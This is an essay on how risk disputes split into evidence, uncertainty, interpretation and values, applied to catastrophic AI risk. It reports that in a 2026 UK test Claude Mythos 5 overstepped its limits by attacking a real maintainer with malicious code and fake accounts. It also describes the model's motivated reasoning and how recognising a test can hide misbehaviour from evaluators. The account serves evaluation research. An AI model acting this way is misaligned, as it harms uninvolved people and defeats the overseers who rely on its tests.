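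Stirling recommends "plural and conditional" advice, in which experts set out several reasonable answers and state the assumptions and values that lead to each. His model is the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, whose reports explain why members made different recommendations. He tried a similar method on GM crops in 1999 with funding from Unilever. Civil servants told him that the results would be "absolutely no use" to policymakers, but he recalls that the responsible minister, Mo Mowlam, was pleased to see the alternatives laid out. This is Stirling's own account of his own method, but it suggests that officials who demand a single answer may misjudge what ministers want.

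Jeffrey's reply has another limitation, which matters more for interpretative ambiguity. Assessors can give a probability only for a well-defined claim. EFSA, in the principles behind its guidance on uncertainty, advises them to define every question well, because the uncertainty of an ill-defined question is "literally unquantifiable". Assessors cannot give the probability that bisphenol A harms the immune system until they decide whether a raised cell count is harm. They could instead give one probability for the raised count and another for disease. But somebody would then have to decide which of the two effects the exposure limit should be based on, and that reopens the dispute over whether a raised count is harm.

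### One claim at a time

Renn often applies his labels to whole risks, but whole risks seldom fit them. For example, he lists low doses of radiation under interpretative ambiguity, although the American argument over them was partly about uncertainty and partly about values.

The distinction works better when applied to a single claim, by asking what would change the mind of someone who doubts it. Suppose a factory leaks a solvent into a river that supplies a town.

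| Claim | What might change a doubter's mind | Kind of dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The water contains 3 micrograms of solvent per litre | A better measurement | Ordinary evidence |
| There is a 5% chance that this amount damages kidneys | More studies or a better model | Uncertainty, with value judgements in some technical choices |
| A raised enzyme level in the blood is harm, even without illness | An argument about what should count as harm | Interpretative |
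| A 5% chance is enough to call the solvent a hazard | An argument about the cost of each error | Normative |
| The factory may not expose people who gain nothing from it | An argument about fairness | Normative |

If people at a meeting asked only whether the solvent was dangerous, they would mix all five claims together. Separating the claims would show the town which ones a laboratory could help with. Values would remain in the second row, where Douglas's objection still applies, but the laboratory could at least list the choices that changed its estimate most.

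The interpretative row is the least stable. An interpretative dispute becomes one about evidence if the doubter wants to know whether the enzyme predicts kidney disease, or one about values if the doubter thinks that no company should alter people's bodies without their consent. The remaining disputes are mostly about convention, such as how abnormal a growth must look before pathologists call it a tumour. Conventions can have large consequences, as in the rat case, but neither a further experiment nor a moral argument will establish a uniquely correct one.

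Such decisions belong in Renn's pre-assessment step, before anyone has results. If the town had agreed beforehand whether a raised enzyme level counts as harm, nobody could have discovered the disagreement afterwards. Interpretative ambiguity, in the strict sense, may therefore often mean that pre-assessment left a definition open. IRGC's 2017 introduction makes assessors and managers jointly responsible for that stage, which seems better for this kind of question than leaving it to toxicologists alone. Toxicologists know what the enzyme does, but the people drinking the water may reasonably want a say in whether a raised level counts as harm.

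Once a dispute is divided into claims, the parties can also fight over which kind each claim is. The factory may present the fourth claim as a technical finding so that its own experts can answer it, and a campaigner may present the second as a matter of values so that an unwelcome study can be ignored. Asking for probabilities would help expose both moves. If the factory's and the campaigner's experts both say 5%, the town can stop commissioning kidney studies for now and discuss how bad it would be to be wrong.

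## Rival readings of the evidence on catastrophic AI risk

The town with solvent in its river could split its argument into separate claims and test some of them in a laboratory. Arguments over *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, mix the same kinds of claims, but the evidence is less direct. The catastrophes people fear, such as mass deaths or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems, have not happened, so people argue from how models behave in tests, how fast research is moving and what forecasters expect.

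### The July 2026 test incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, tests whether new models can break into computer networks. In July 2026 it asked several models to retrieve protected data from simulated networks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes such tests as deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters off. Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, went beyond the exercise. In the worst run, it attacked a real person who had no part in the test by submitting malicious code to a software project they maintained and creating fake accounts to press for its acceptance. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

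According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. The test was also partly at fault. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that the instructions for some exercises prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution. According to The Record, the institute asked people to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance".

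The institute and Anthropic shared their findings and published separate analyses on 23 October. Neither disputes what the model did, but it is hard to know what to infer from the reasons it gave and from the better results of later models.

#### A mistake or an excuse

Many models write out their reasoning in a *chain of thought* as they work. In its chain of thought, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. The most forgiving interpretation is that the model mistook a real person for a simulated one. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August the institute was still unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

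In July, Anthropic had already taken the forgiving view of three other incidents, in which its models attacked real systems during tests that were supposed to be offline, and called them closer to operational failures. By September, after further experiments, it had concluded that its models leaned towards calling the internet simulated in their reasoning, despite considerable evidence that it was real. It regretted making strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed".

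The less forgiving interpretation is that the model's reasoning favoured whatever conclusion would let it carry on with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) call this "motivated reasoning" in the institute's full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. To test this, they took the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 had to rely on just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 clarifications that hinted or stated outright that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue in a simulator with no internet access, and separately asked it whether the attack would harm a real person.

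After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16 in place, it continued in all 25 runs. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing.) When they added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but even 3% would worry a company that wanted to leave the model unsupervised.

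Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 types of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that an AI ran the project because it contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers keep such files. Other arguments were circular. The model reasoned that the exercise had to be solvable and that attacking the maintainer was the only way left, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. The researchers found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these errors, which counts against explaining them by a simple lack of ability.

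Training largely on simulated networks might lead a model to expect another one, which could explain the errors. It does not explain why the attacks continued in conditions where the same model, when asked, answered that a real person would be hurt. This gap between answers and behaviour is less clear for other models. Six of seven models showed a gap when the researchers asked whether an attack would harm a real person, but the gap was clear in only three when they asked just whether the maintainer was real.

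Most of this disagreement comes from uncertainty. Anthropic changed its mind because it ran new experiments, and better ones might change it again. The rest is interpretative and depends on what "belief" means. If it means what a system reports, then for much of the original run Mythos 5 believed that its target was simulated. If it means whatever would change the system's behaviour, the 16 clarifications suggest that the model's view of the maintainer hardly mattered. No experiment can decide which meaning to use, but a company or regulator could avoid the word by asking only whether the model stops when it is told that a person is real.

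#### Better conduct or a recognised test

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated security exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The table lists each company's models roughly in order of release.

| Model | Company | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
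| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |

Only Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 improved, while OpenAI's became worse. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because most of its runs ended early, when the model reached the limit on how much text it could handle.

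The newer Anthropic models also wrote more often that they might be in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as their makers intend. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while the institute cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised the test. Anthropic's reason is that extra alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a test that was not part of the training. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Anthropic was itself cautious about how far simulation results carry over to the real world when it wrote in September about its replication of a different incident.

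Mythos 5 wrote about the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of samples. If it attacked only in the other 98%, its attack rate in those was about 61%. Suppose Opus 5 attacked at the same rate when it suspected nothing, and never attacked when it suspected a test. By this rough calculation, it would have had to recognise the test in about 98% of runs to bring its overall attack rate down to 1%.

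Estimates of recognition from other tests are much lower. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's own scores, which come from tools that examine a model's internals rather than what it writes. By that measure, recognising that it was being tested influenced a choice the model made in 32% of audits of Opus 5 and 36% of audits of Opus 5.5. If recognition had been 32% and nothing else had changed, the attack rate would have been about 42%. The comparison is rough because the audits cover different situations, and a security exercise with no permitted solution may be easier to recognise as a test than most. Still, it would be surprising if recognition accounted for the whole drop.

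That does not make the newer models safe. If a model recognises 90% of tests and attacks in a tenth of the cases it does not recognise, testers will record an attack rate of 1%. In real use, where there is no test to recognise, the rate could be 10%. Counting how often a model writes that it suspects a test might not reveal the problem. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing so in its reasoning. Results also depend on the scenario. In Anthropic's replication, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved in similar ways about 30% of the time, a real improvement but a much smaller one than in the institute's exercises.

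Both organisations can accept all these rates, so their disagreement passes the first step of the two-step test for interpretative ambiguity. At the second step, most of it is uncertainty, which researchers could reduce by making exercises harder to recognise, or by comparing attack rates in runs with and without internal signs of recognition. cheema complains that Anthropic has published little on how recognition changes its newest model's behaviour, in either direction.

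A model's suspicions can bias its test record in either direction. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested has a reason to behave well, but one that suspects its surroundings are fake may conclude that an attack will hurt nobody. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it attacked more often than any model except Mythos 5. It may therefore behave better on the real internet than its record suggests, while Opus 5.5 may behave worse.

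Even if evaluators knew exactly when models suspect a test, they could still disagree about how to interpret the models' behaviour. Suppose a model writes that it may be in a test, adds that the consequences could be real anyway, and stops. Anthropic asks for roughly this in its published guidance for Claude, so it could reasonably count the behaviour as good conduct. Others could reply that behaviour only counts as evidence when the model does not suspect a test. An attack on a target that the model considers fake is also open to interpretation. Like the extra Th17 cells in mice exposed to bisphenol A, it could be a harm in its own right, an early sign of harm or a harmless response.

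Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such attacks as important evidence of failure even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. They have a good factual reason, since in July a model wrote this and was wrong. But the recommendation also involves a value judgement about inductive risk, or how bad each possible error would be. An evaluator who follows it will sometimes raise an alarm over play-acting, and one who ignores it may approve a model that attacks strangers.

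#### Lessons from a chimp

The institute's own staff had criticised research of this kind a year earlier. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compared studies of AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that a model's makers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. It found that researchers in both fields attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. The best-known ape was Nim, a chimpanzee who learned to make signs. Herbert Terrace, who ran the Nim project, first thought that Nim was forming sentences, but after studying the video recordings he concluded that Nim was largely imitating his teachers.

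The criticism about anecdotes applies less to the October investigation than to many earlier studies. Järviniemi and colleagues ran hundreds of trials, compared models and changed one piece of information at a time to see what affected behaviour. They use excerpts from the models' reasoning as illustrations, and say they chose them for clarity. The original anecdote is also defensible, because a single attack on a real person proves that such attacks can happen, though it doesn't show how often they do.

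The criticism about human traits has more force. "Motivated reasoning" is a term from human psychology. The researchers think the "motivation" was probably to finish the task, but admit that this is hard to analyse and that they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model. Much of their evidence comes from the models' own words, which nobody knows how to verify. They also used Opus 5, one of the models under test, to run the simulations and classify the results. None of this affects the main finding, which can be stated without psychological terms. Mythos 5 kept attacking when it had clear information that a target was real, and the bad arguments in its answers all favoured continuing.

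Summerfield and colleagues' point about theory is the hardest to answer. A theory would let researchers predict which situations produce attacks, and so reduce uncertainty about behaviour outside the test. Without one, they have to build more exercises and hope they resemble the situations that matter. UK AISI itself has described tests for misalignment as nascent, since they must establish whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance, not just whether it can.

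### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If AI systems took over most of the work of building their successors, AI might advance faster than the work to make it safe. The pace of AI research is therefore evidence about catastrophic risk. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave two accounts of that pace within two months.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up the laboratory's progress. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026), its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News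 International (2026) reported the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (Gemini is the laboratory's family of models).

The two accounts can both be true because they compare the same progress with different things. The October report compared it with earlier progress, while calling AI a major factor requires comparing that progress with what would have happened without AI. Suppose a laboratory's index rises by 20 points every year. This year the remaining problems are harder, and its researchers alone would have managed only 14 points, but AI tools add six. The index still rises by 20, so progress has not sped up, but AI produced 30% of the gain, which most people would call a major factor.

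A second reason is that a project's slowest parts limit its overall speed. Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time in a research project, and AI makes that part ten times faster. The whole project then takes 73% as long as before, which makes it about 1.4 times as fast. An engineer who watched only the coding would call the change revolutionary, while a director who watched the whole project would see a useful gain that a shortage of computing power could easily cancel.

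There may also have been a real change between October and late November, when Google was releasing new models quickly. The interviewer's question was about releases, while the report was about a capability index, so the answers could differ. Releasing a model sooner does not necessarily mean the next one improves faster.

This disagreement is mainly due to a missing fact, and very little of it is about how to interpret an accepted result. Nobody outside the laboratory knows how far the index would have risen without AI, and perhaps nobody inside does either. In principle, a laboratory could learn more by assigning some projects at random to teams without AI tools, but this would be expensive, and a company racing its competitors will probably not volunteer.

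The interpretative question is which comparison should count as a warning. Someone who fears a sudden acceleration will watch the trend, which looked reassuring in October. Someone who fears that people will lose control of the research will watch AI's share of the work, which could grow for years while the trend stays flat. The choice depends partly on how early one wants a warning, and that is a question of values, because an early warning may slow useful research for nothing and a late one may leave no time to respond.

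### Long-run forecasts

Some people think AI will probably cause a catastrophe this century, and others put the chance far below 1%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt to find out why they disagree.

In 2023, researchers brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk from AI. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts in AI or related fields. The 11 "sceptical" ones were mostly superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events a year or so ahead. Over about two months, the participants exchanged arguments and looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds. The concerned group gave a median chance of 20% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse without recovery.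 The sceptics' median was 0.12%, and neither group moved much towards the other.

One of the best questions the researchers found was whether independent evaluators would report by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Although both groups cared about the answer, the researchers expected it to close only about one point of the 20-point gap. The next table uses invented figures to show how this can happen.

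| | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 50% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe if they do | 22% | 0.66% |
| Risk of catastrophe if they do not | 18% | 0.06% |
| Risk today | 20% | 0.12% |

Each group's current estimate is the average of its two conditional estimates, weighted by how likely it thinks each result is. If evaluators found the abilities, the sceptics would raise their estimate more than fivefold, but the gap between the groups would grow to about 21 percentage points because the concerned group's estimate would rise by more points. If evaluators found nothing, the gap would shrink to about 18. Either result would move both groups in the same direction, so even a result that everybody accepts may leave them nearly as far apart as before.

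The groups differed in what they found persuasive. Sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments and wanted real-world demonstrations. The July 2026 incident is closer to what they asked for than anything available in 2023, although the model attacked a stranger's project and did not copy itself or resist shutdown. The groups were much closer when asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or in people's well-being. The sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of their disagreement about this century was therefore about timing.

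The study was small, and the researchers chose the participants because they disagreed, so its medians don't show what experts in general believe. It is also now old for a fast-moving field. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute asked a panel in April and May when AI would outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Someone who knew only the 2024 study might not have expected the superforecasters to give the slightly earlier date.

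But these results do not show that the old gap has closed, because the participants were different and the question was about what AI will be able to do, not whether it will kill people. Two forecasters could both write "2047" and give estimates of the danger that differ by a factor of a hundred. The phrase "assuming that it happens this century" also leaves out the chance that it doesn't.

#### Normal technology or superintelligence

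*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case against expecting a sudden catastrophe. They compare AI with electricity, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt them. They argue that adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work, and slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings laid out around steam engines. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades and people to keep control of it through familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on access.

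In *AI 2027* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues described the opposite scenario, in which AI takes over AI research and soon produces *superintelligence*, systems far better than people at nearly everything. Slow adoption elsewhere would then matter much less, because an AI laboratory can adopt its own tools at once. Google DeepMind's two statements therefore matter beyond one company. Both camps can accept that test scores have risen very quickly, but they disagree about whether fast progress inside a laboratory can become power over the world outside it.

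Fast progress alone does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose argument is mainly about adoption and control, and slow adoption does not refute Kokotajlo. The dispute resembles the one over low-dose radiation, in which people fit different curves to the same data. Members of both camps later wrote a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which they agreed that an AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon, but still disagreed about whether it was coming soon. This suggests that a large part of the dispute is uncertainty, which time may resolve too late to be useful.

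Part of the disagreement is about values. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make society more resilient whichever forecast is right, and they worry that restricting who may develop powerful AI would concentrate power in a few organisations. Someone who shared their forecast but cared less about concentrated power might support the restrictions as insurance. Conversely, someone could accept the sceptics' risk estimate of 0.12% and still demand drastic action, because in a world of about eight billion people it implies nearly ten million expected deaths.

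### Two expert panels

Governments have asked groups of scientists to sort through these arguments. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, came out in February 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the work, and more than 100 independent experts contributed. A panel nominated by over 30 governments and international organisations advised them, but the writers have the final say on the content.

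The International AI Safety Report usually presents expert disagreement in words. On the risk that people could lose control of AI, its 2025 edition reported that some experts considered it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This wording is fair to each view, but it does not tell a minister how many experts hold it or what evidence would change their minds. It also mixes two kinds of judgement. "Implausible" and "likely" are estimates of probability, whereas "serious enough to deserve attention" depends on how one weighs a small chance of a terrible outcome. An expert who calls the risk implausible and one who thinks it deserves attention might both put its probability at 1%.

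Bengio and his colleagues do not recommend policies or say what level of risk is tolerable, so in Renn's terms they characterise the risk and leave its evaluation to governments. They come closest to evaluation when they describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before the evidence is firm may adopt useless or harmful rules, and governments that wait may be unprepared when the harm arrives. They do not weigh one error against the other. In the 2026 edition of their report, they also warn that models have become better at telling tests from real use, which weakens some of the evidence that the rest of the assessment depends on.

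The UN General Assembly created a newer body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Their task is to bring together existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". This task is close to Renn's definition of characterisation, though it also covers benefits.

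Neither arrangement keeps values out entirely. The General Assembly limited the UN panel to non-military uses of AI, so diplomats excluded weapons before the panel's scientists looked at the evidence. The International AI Safety Report covers only general-purpose AI, which leaves out many systems already used to decide who gets a loan or a job interview. Renn would have people settle such limits openly, in pre-assessment. The panels could make their accounts of disagreement more useful by borrowing from the forecasters and asking experts for the probability of each risk, what would change that estimate, and, separately, how they weigh the two errors in the evidence dilemma. A minister could then tell whether two experts who give opposite advice disagree about the risk or about which error is worse.

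## How much AI risk is tolerable, and who sets the level

Even if a panel gave a minister a probability for each risk, she would still have to decide what to do about it. Suppose every expert agreed that building superintelligence carried a 10% chance of killing everyone, and would otherwise make people far richer and healthier. One minister might reject the project at once. Another might argue that everyone now alive will die anyway, and that the AI might cure most of what kills them. Both accept the 10% estimate, so their disagreement is normative. Economists and philosophers have worked out in some detail how people who share an estimate can reach opposite answers.

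### Growth against extinction

In *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones models how long a society should use an AI that makes its economy grow very fast but might kill everyone. The figures here come from the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023).

In the simplest form of the model, consumption per person grows by 10% a year while the AI runs, about five times the usual American rate. Each year of use also brings a 1% chance of extinction, a figure that Jones says he made up for illustration. Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly chance of extinction, and v the value of a year of life, counted in years of consumption. Another year of AI is worth having as long as δ × v is smaller than g, so society should stop when

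v = g / δ

With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, that happens when v reaches 10. In the United States v is now about 6, because the average person consumes about $40,000 a year and policymakers' usual valuations imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000. v rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose and each extra dollar does less for them.

How fast v rises depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, however rich a person is. Consumption then has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10, which takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is about one in three. If γ is 2, satisfaction has a ceiling, and v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's. In that case v reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%,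 which takes four and a half years and carries a total extinction risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the stopping value is 5, which Americans have already passed, so they should never switch the AI on.

In a fuller version of the model, society takes the whole risk at once, when it adopts the AI. Jones also considers cases where the AI delivers infinite consumption, or halves the death rate so that people live 200 years instead of 100. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth taking in each case.

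| γ | First version, at 1% a year | One-off risk for 10% growth | One-off risk for infinite consumption | One-off risk for 10% growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 in the one-off cases) | 33% | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite wealth justifies hardly more risk than fast growth, because people are already fairly close to the maximum utility they can get from consumption. Longer lives justify much more risk, because the gain and the possible loss are both years of life.

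Each cell of this table depends on γ, which is partly a judgement about how much wealth is worth, so a minister who received only one cell might mistake it for a finding. Jones finds values of 1 or less unappealing because they imply that infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Judging an assumption by its implications is reasonable, but someone with a different view of those implications can then choose a different assumption.

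People with the same γ may disagree too. If γ is 2 and the yearly risk is 1%, v is 13 for someone who consumes twice the American average, so the AI is already too dangerous for them. For someone who consumes half the average, v is 2.5, and that person should want the AI to run until their consumption has more than tripled. Jones concludes more generally that poor people would be more willing than rich people to gamble with their lives for higher living standards. But his model assumes that everybody's consumption grows at the same rate. A poor worker who expects to lose a job to AI may have little reason to gamble.

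The model also leaves out the option of waiting until the AI is safer. Houlden (2024) added this option in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, and after a later correction to his code, the model had cases where a pause is the best choice. A risk that is tolerable in Renn's sense must still be reduced. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, or $5,000 a year over twenty years. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

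### People alive now and people not yet born

In Jones's model, giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the tolerable level of AI risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. If AI brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen lives, more weight on the future lowers the tolerable risk, which falls to zero in the limit. With γ at 2, one such change in the weighting lowers it from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if the AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%, because longer lives mean a larger population in every later generation and the planner adds up everyone's welfare. Many people who care about future generations would reject this conclusion, because they want there to be descendants at all and would find a 91% chance of having none unacceptable.

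The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to publicise the danger, has worked through the opposite view. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the people alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, the launch raises life expectancy when

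(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. At a risk of exactly 97% the average comes to 42 years, two more than without the launch, although everybody would almost certainly die at once.

Bostrom does not recommend accepting 97%, and the figure depends heavily on his assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%. If people discounted each future year by 3%, a rate he uses in his later models, it would be about 44%. He also notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. He represents this reluctance with a curve from health economics. Someone whose preferences followed that curve would refuse the coin flip, but their threshold would fall only from 97% to about 93%, because the possible gain of 1,400 years is so large. Here, as in Jones's model, the case for taking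 a large risk rests mainly on longer lives. Whether AI can provide them is a factual question, and nobody has much evidence on it.

The choice of whom to count matters even more in deciding how long to wait. Bostrom assumes that about one person in 40 dies each year. If a launch today had a 20% chance of killing everyone, a year's delay would by itself lower a person's chance of a long life from 80% to 78%. Delay is then worthwhile only if a year of safety research lowers the risk by more than two percentage points. For many sets of assumptions, he favours moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing for some months or a few years, because researchers can learn most when they have the real system to test. He also warns that a badly run pause could do harm, for example by driving the work into secret military programmes.

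Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would not count ordinary deaths as a reason against waiting, because the species outlives them. They would count the chance that something else wipes out humanity in the meantime. If that chance is 0.1% a year, a year's delay lowers the chance of survival by less than 0.1 percentage points. If safety research were lowering the risk from AI by half a point a year, the earlier calculation, which counts ordinary deaths, would favor launching, while this one would favor waiting, even though both use the same facts.

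Bostrom reached something like the second result in 2003, when he showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In the preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he had planned to cover this view too but left it out because of length. Replying to a critic in an online discussion of the paper, he said that he would not endorse counting only living people as a complete ethics, but that it might be one voice in a "moral parliament".

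Critics doubt that readers will keep the qualification in mind. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly an argument for going faster, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances in *Full speed ahead*. By Bostrom's reasoning, older people should want an earlier launch because they have less time to wait. Häggström, who is 58, worries that he may not live to 65, but his concern is AI. He and Bostrom may disagree less about ethics than about how likely disaster is.

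### The objection that nobody consented

Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers comparing it to risky surgery for severe heart disease. The patient will die fairly soon without the operation, but may either die on the table or live for many more years if they have it. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, so doing nothing is not safe either.

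But in the surgery analogy, the patient decides whether to have the operation. A surgeon who operated on an unwilling patient would be doing wrong even if the operation raised the patient's life expectancy, and a company that launched a superintelligence would in effect be operating on eight billion people, some of whom had refused. People who hold this view object to a launch at a 10% risk, and might object at 1%, because they are troubled by who makes the decision.

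One reply to the demand for consent is that governments impose most public risks without it. They build power stations and approve vaccines without asking every citizen, and a ban on superintelligence would also bind sick people who wanted to take the risk. Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict, and expects the old, the ill and the poor to gain more from an early launch. Unanimous consent is therefore too much to ask, but it doesn't follow that a private company may decide, since the governments that build power stations have at least been elected and people can take them to court.

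### Borrowing limits from other dangers

Regulators have already set limits for dangers that people do not choose. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of human extinction would expose everyone to the same yearly chance of death, which is ten times the British limit for a member of the public.

The case for borrowing that limit is that it makes no difference to victims which industry kills them. A government that would shut a chemical plant for exposing its neighbours to such a risk ought to explain why it lets a software company impose the same risk. The limit may even be too lenient, because it doesn't count the people who would never be born. Among the forecasters described earlier, the sceptics' median estimate of 0.12% is about 1 in 64,000 a year when spread evenly over the years to 2100, which is well below the limit. The concerned group's 20% is about 1 in 350 a year, far above it.

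There are also good reasons to doubt the limit. Nobody could show that a laboratory had met it, because estimates of the chance of extinction from AI rest on argument and judgement, whereas engineers can estimate the danger from a chemical plant partly from records of failed valves and past leaks. The limit also applies whatever the benefit, which is easier to defend for a paint factory than for a technology that might prevent more deaths than it risks.

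The choice of which limit to borrow also matters. The British limit on individual risk ignores how many people die together. Jones makes the same simplification when he treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population, though he admits that many people feel the two are different. Extending the British benchmark for accidents with many victims to eight billion deaths, using the 1/N rule, would permit a chance of about 1 in 800 billion a year. No one could demonstrate that any human activity is that safe. The borrowed figure seems most useful for challenging anyone who wants to run a larger risk with AI to explain what makes it different.

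### What the public says it would accept

Surveys suggest that people want AI to be very safe, but they provide less evidence about how much risk people would accept in exchange for benefits. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians surveyed expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) puts the risk of death from commercial flying at 1 in 30 million per flight, with about 150 deaths a year. It reports that expert assessments put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher, and that AI experts put it 30,000 times higher.

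Noetel compares the gap to five Dreamliners crashing every day. This seems to come from multiplying 4,000 by 150, which gives 600,000 deaths a year. Nobody is observing those deaths, so the figure must be an average that includes a small chance of a very large disaster. Across the world's population, it comes to about 1 in 13,000 per person per year. So an estimate that misses the aviation standard by a factor of 4,000 would fall just inside the British limit for the public, though the AI experts' higher figure would be several times that limit.

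The survey question also did not mention any trade-off for safety, and without one, hardly anyone would say that AI should be more dangerous than an aeroplane. A respondent who wants aviation-level safety might or might not accept more risk for a cure for cancer. A flight is also a much clearer unit than "AI systems", which might mean one conversation with a chatbot or a whole industry.

The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 64% of Australians surveyed said AI's potential risks to society outweighed its potential benefits, up from 52% in 2024, while 34% said the reverse, down from 45%. These figures don't establish a tolerable level of risk, because someone who thinks the risks outweigh the benefits may want a ban or only better rules.

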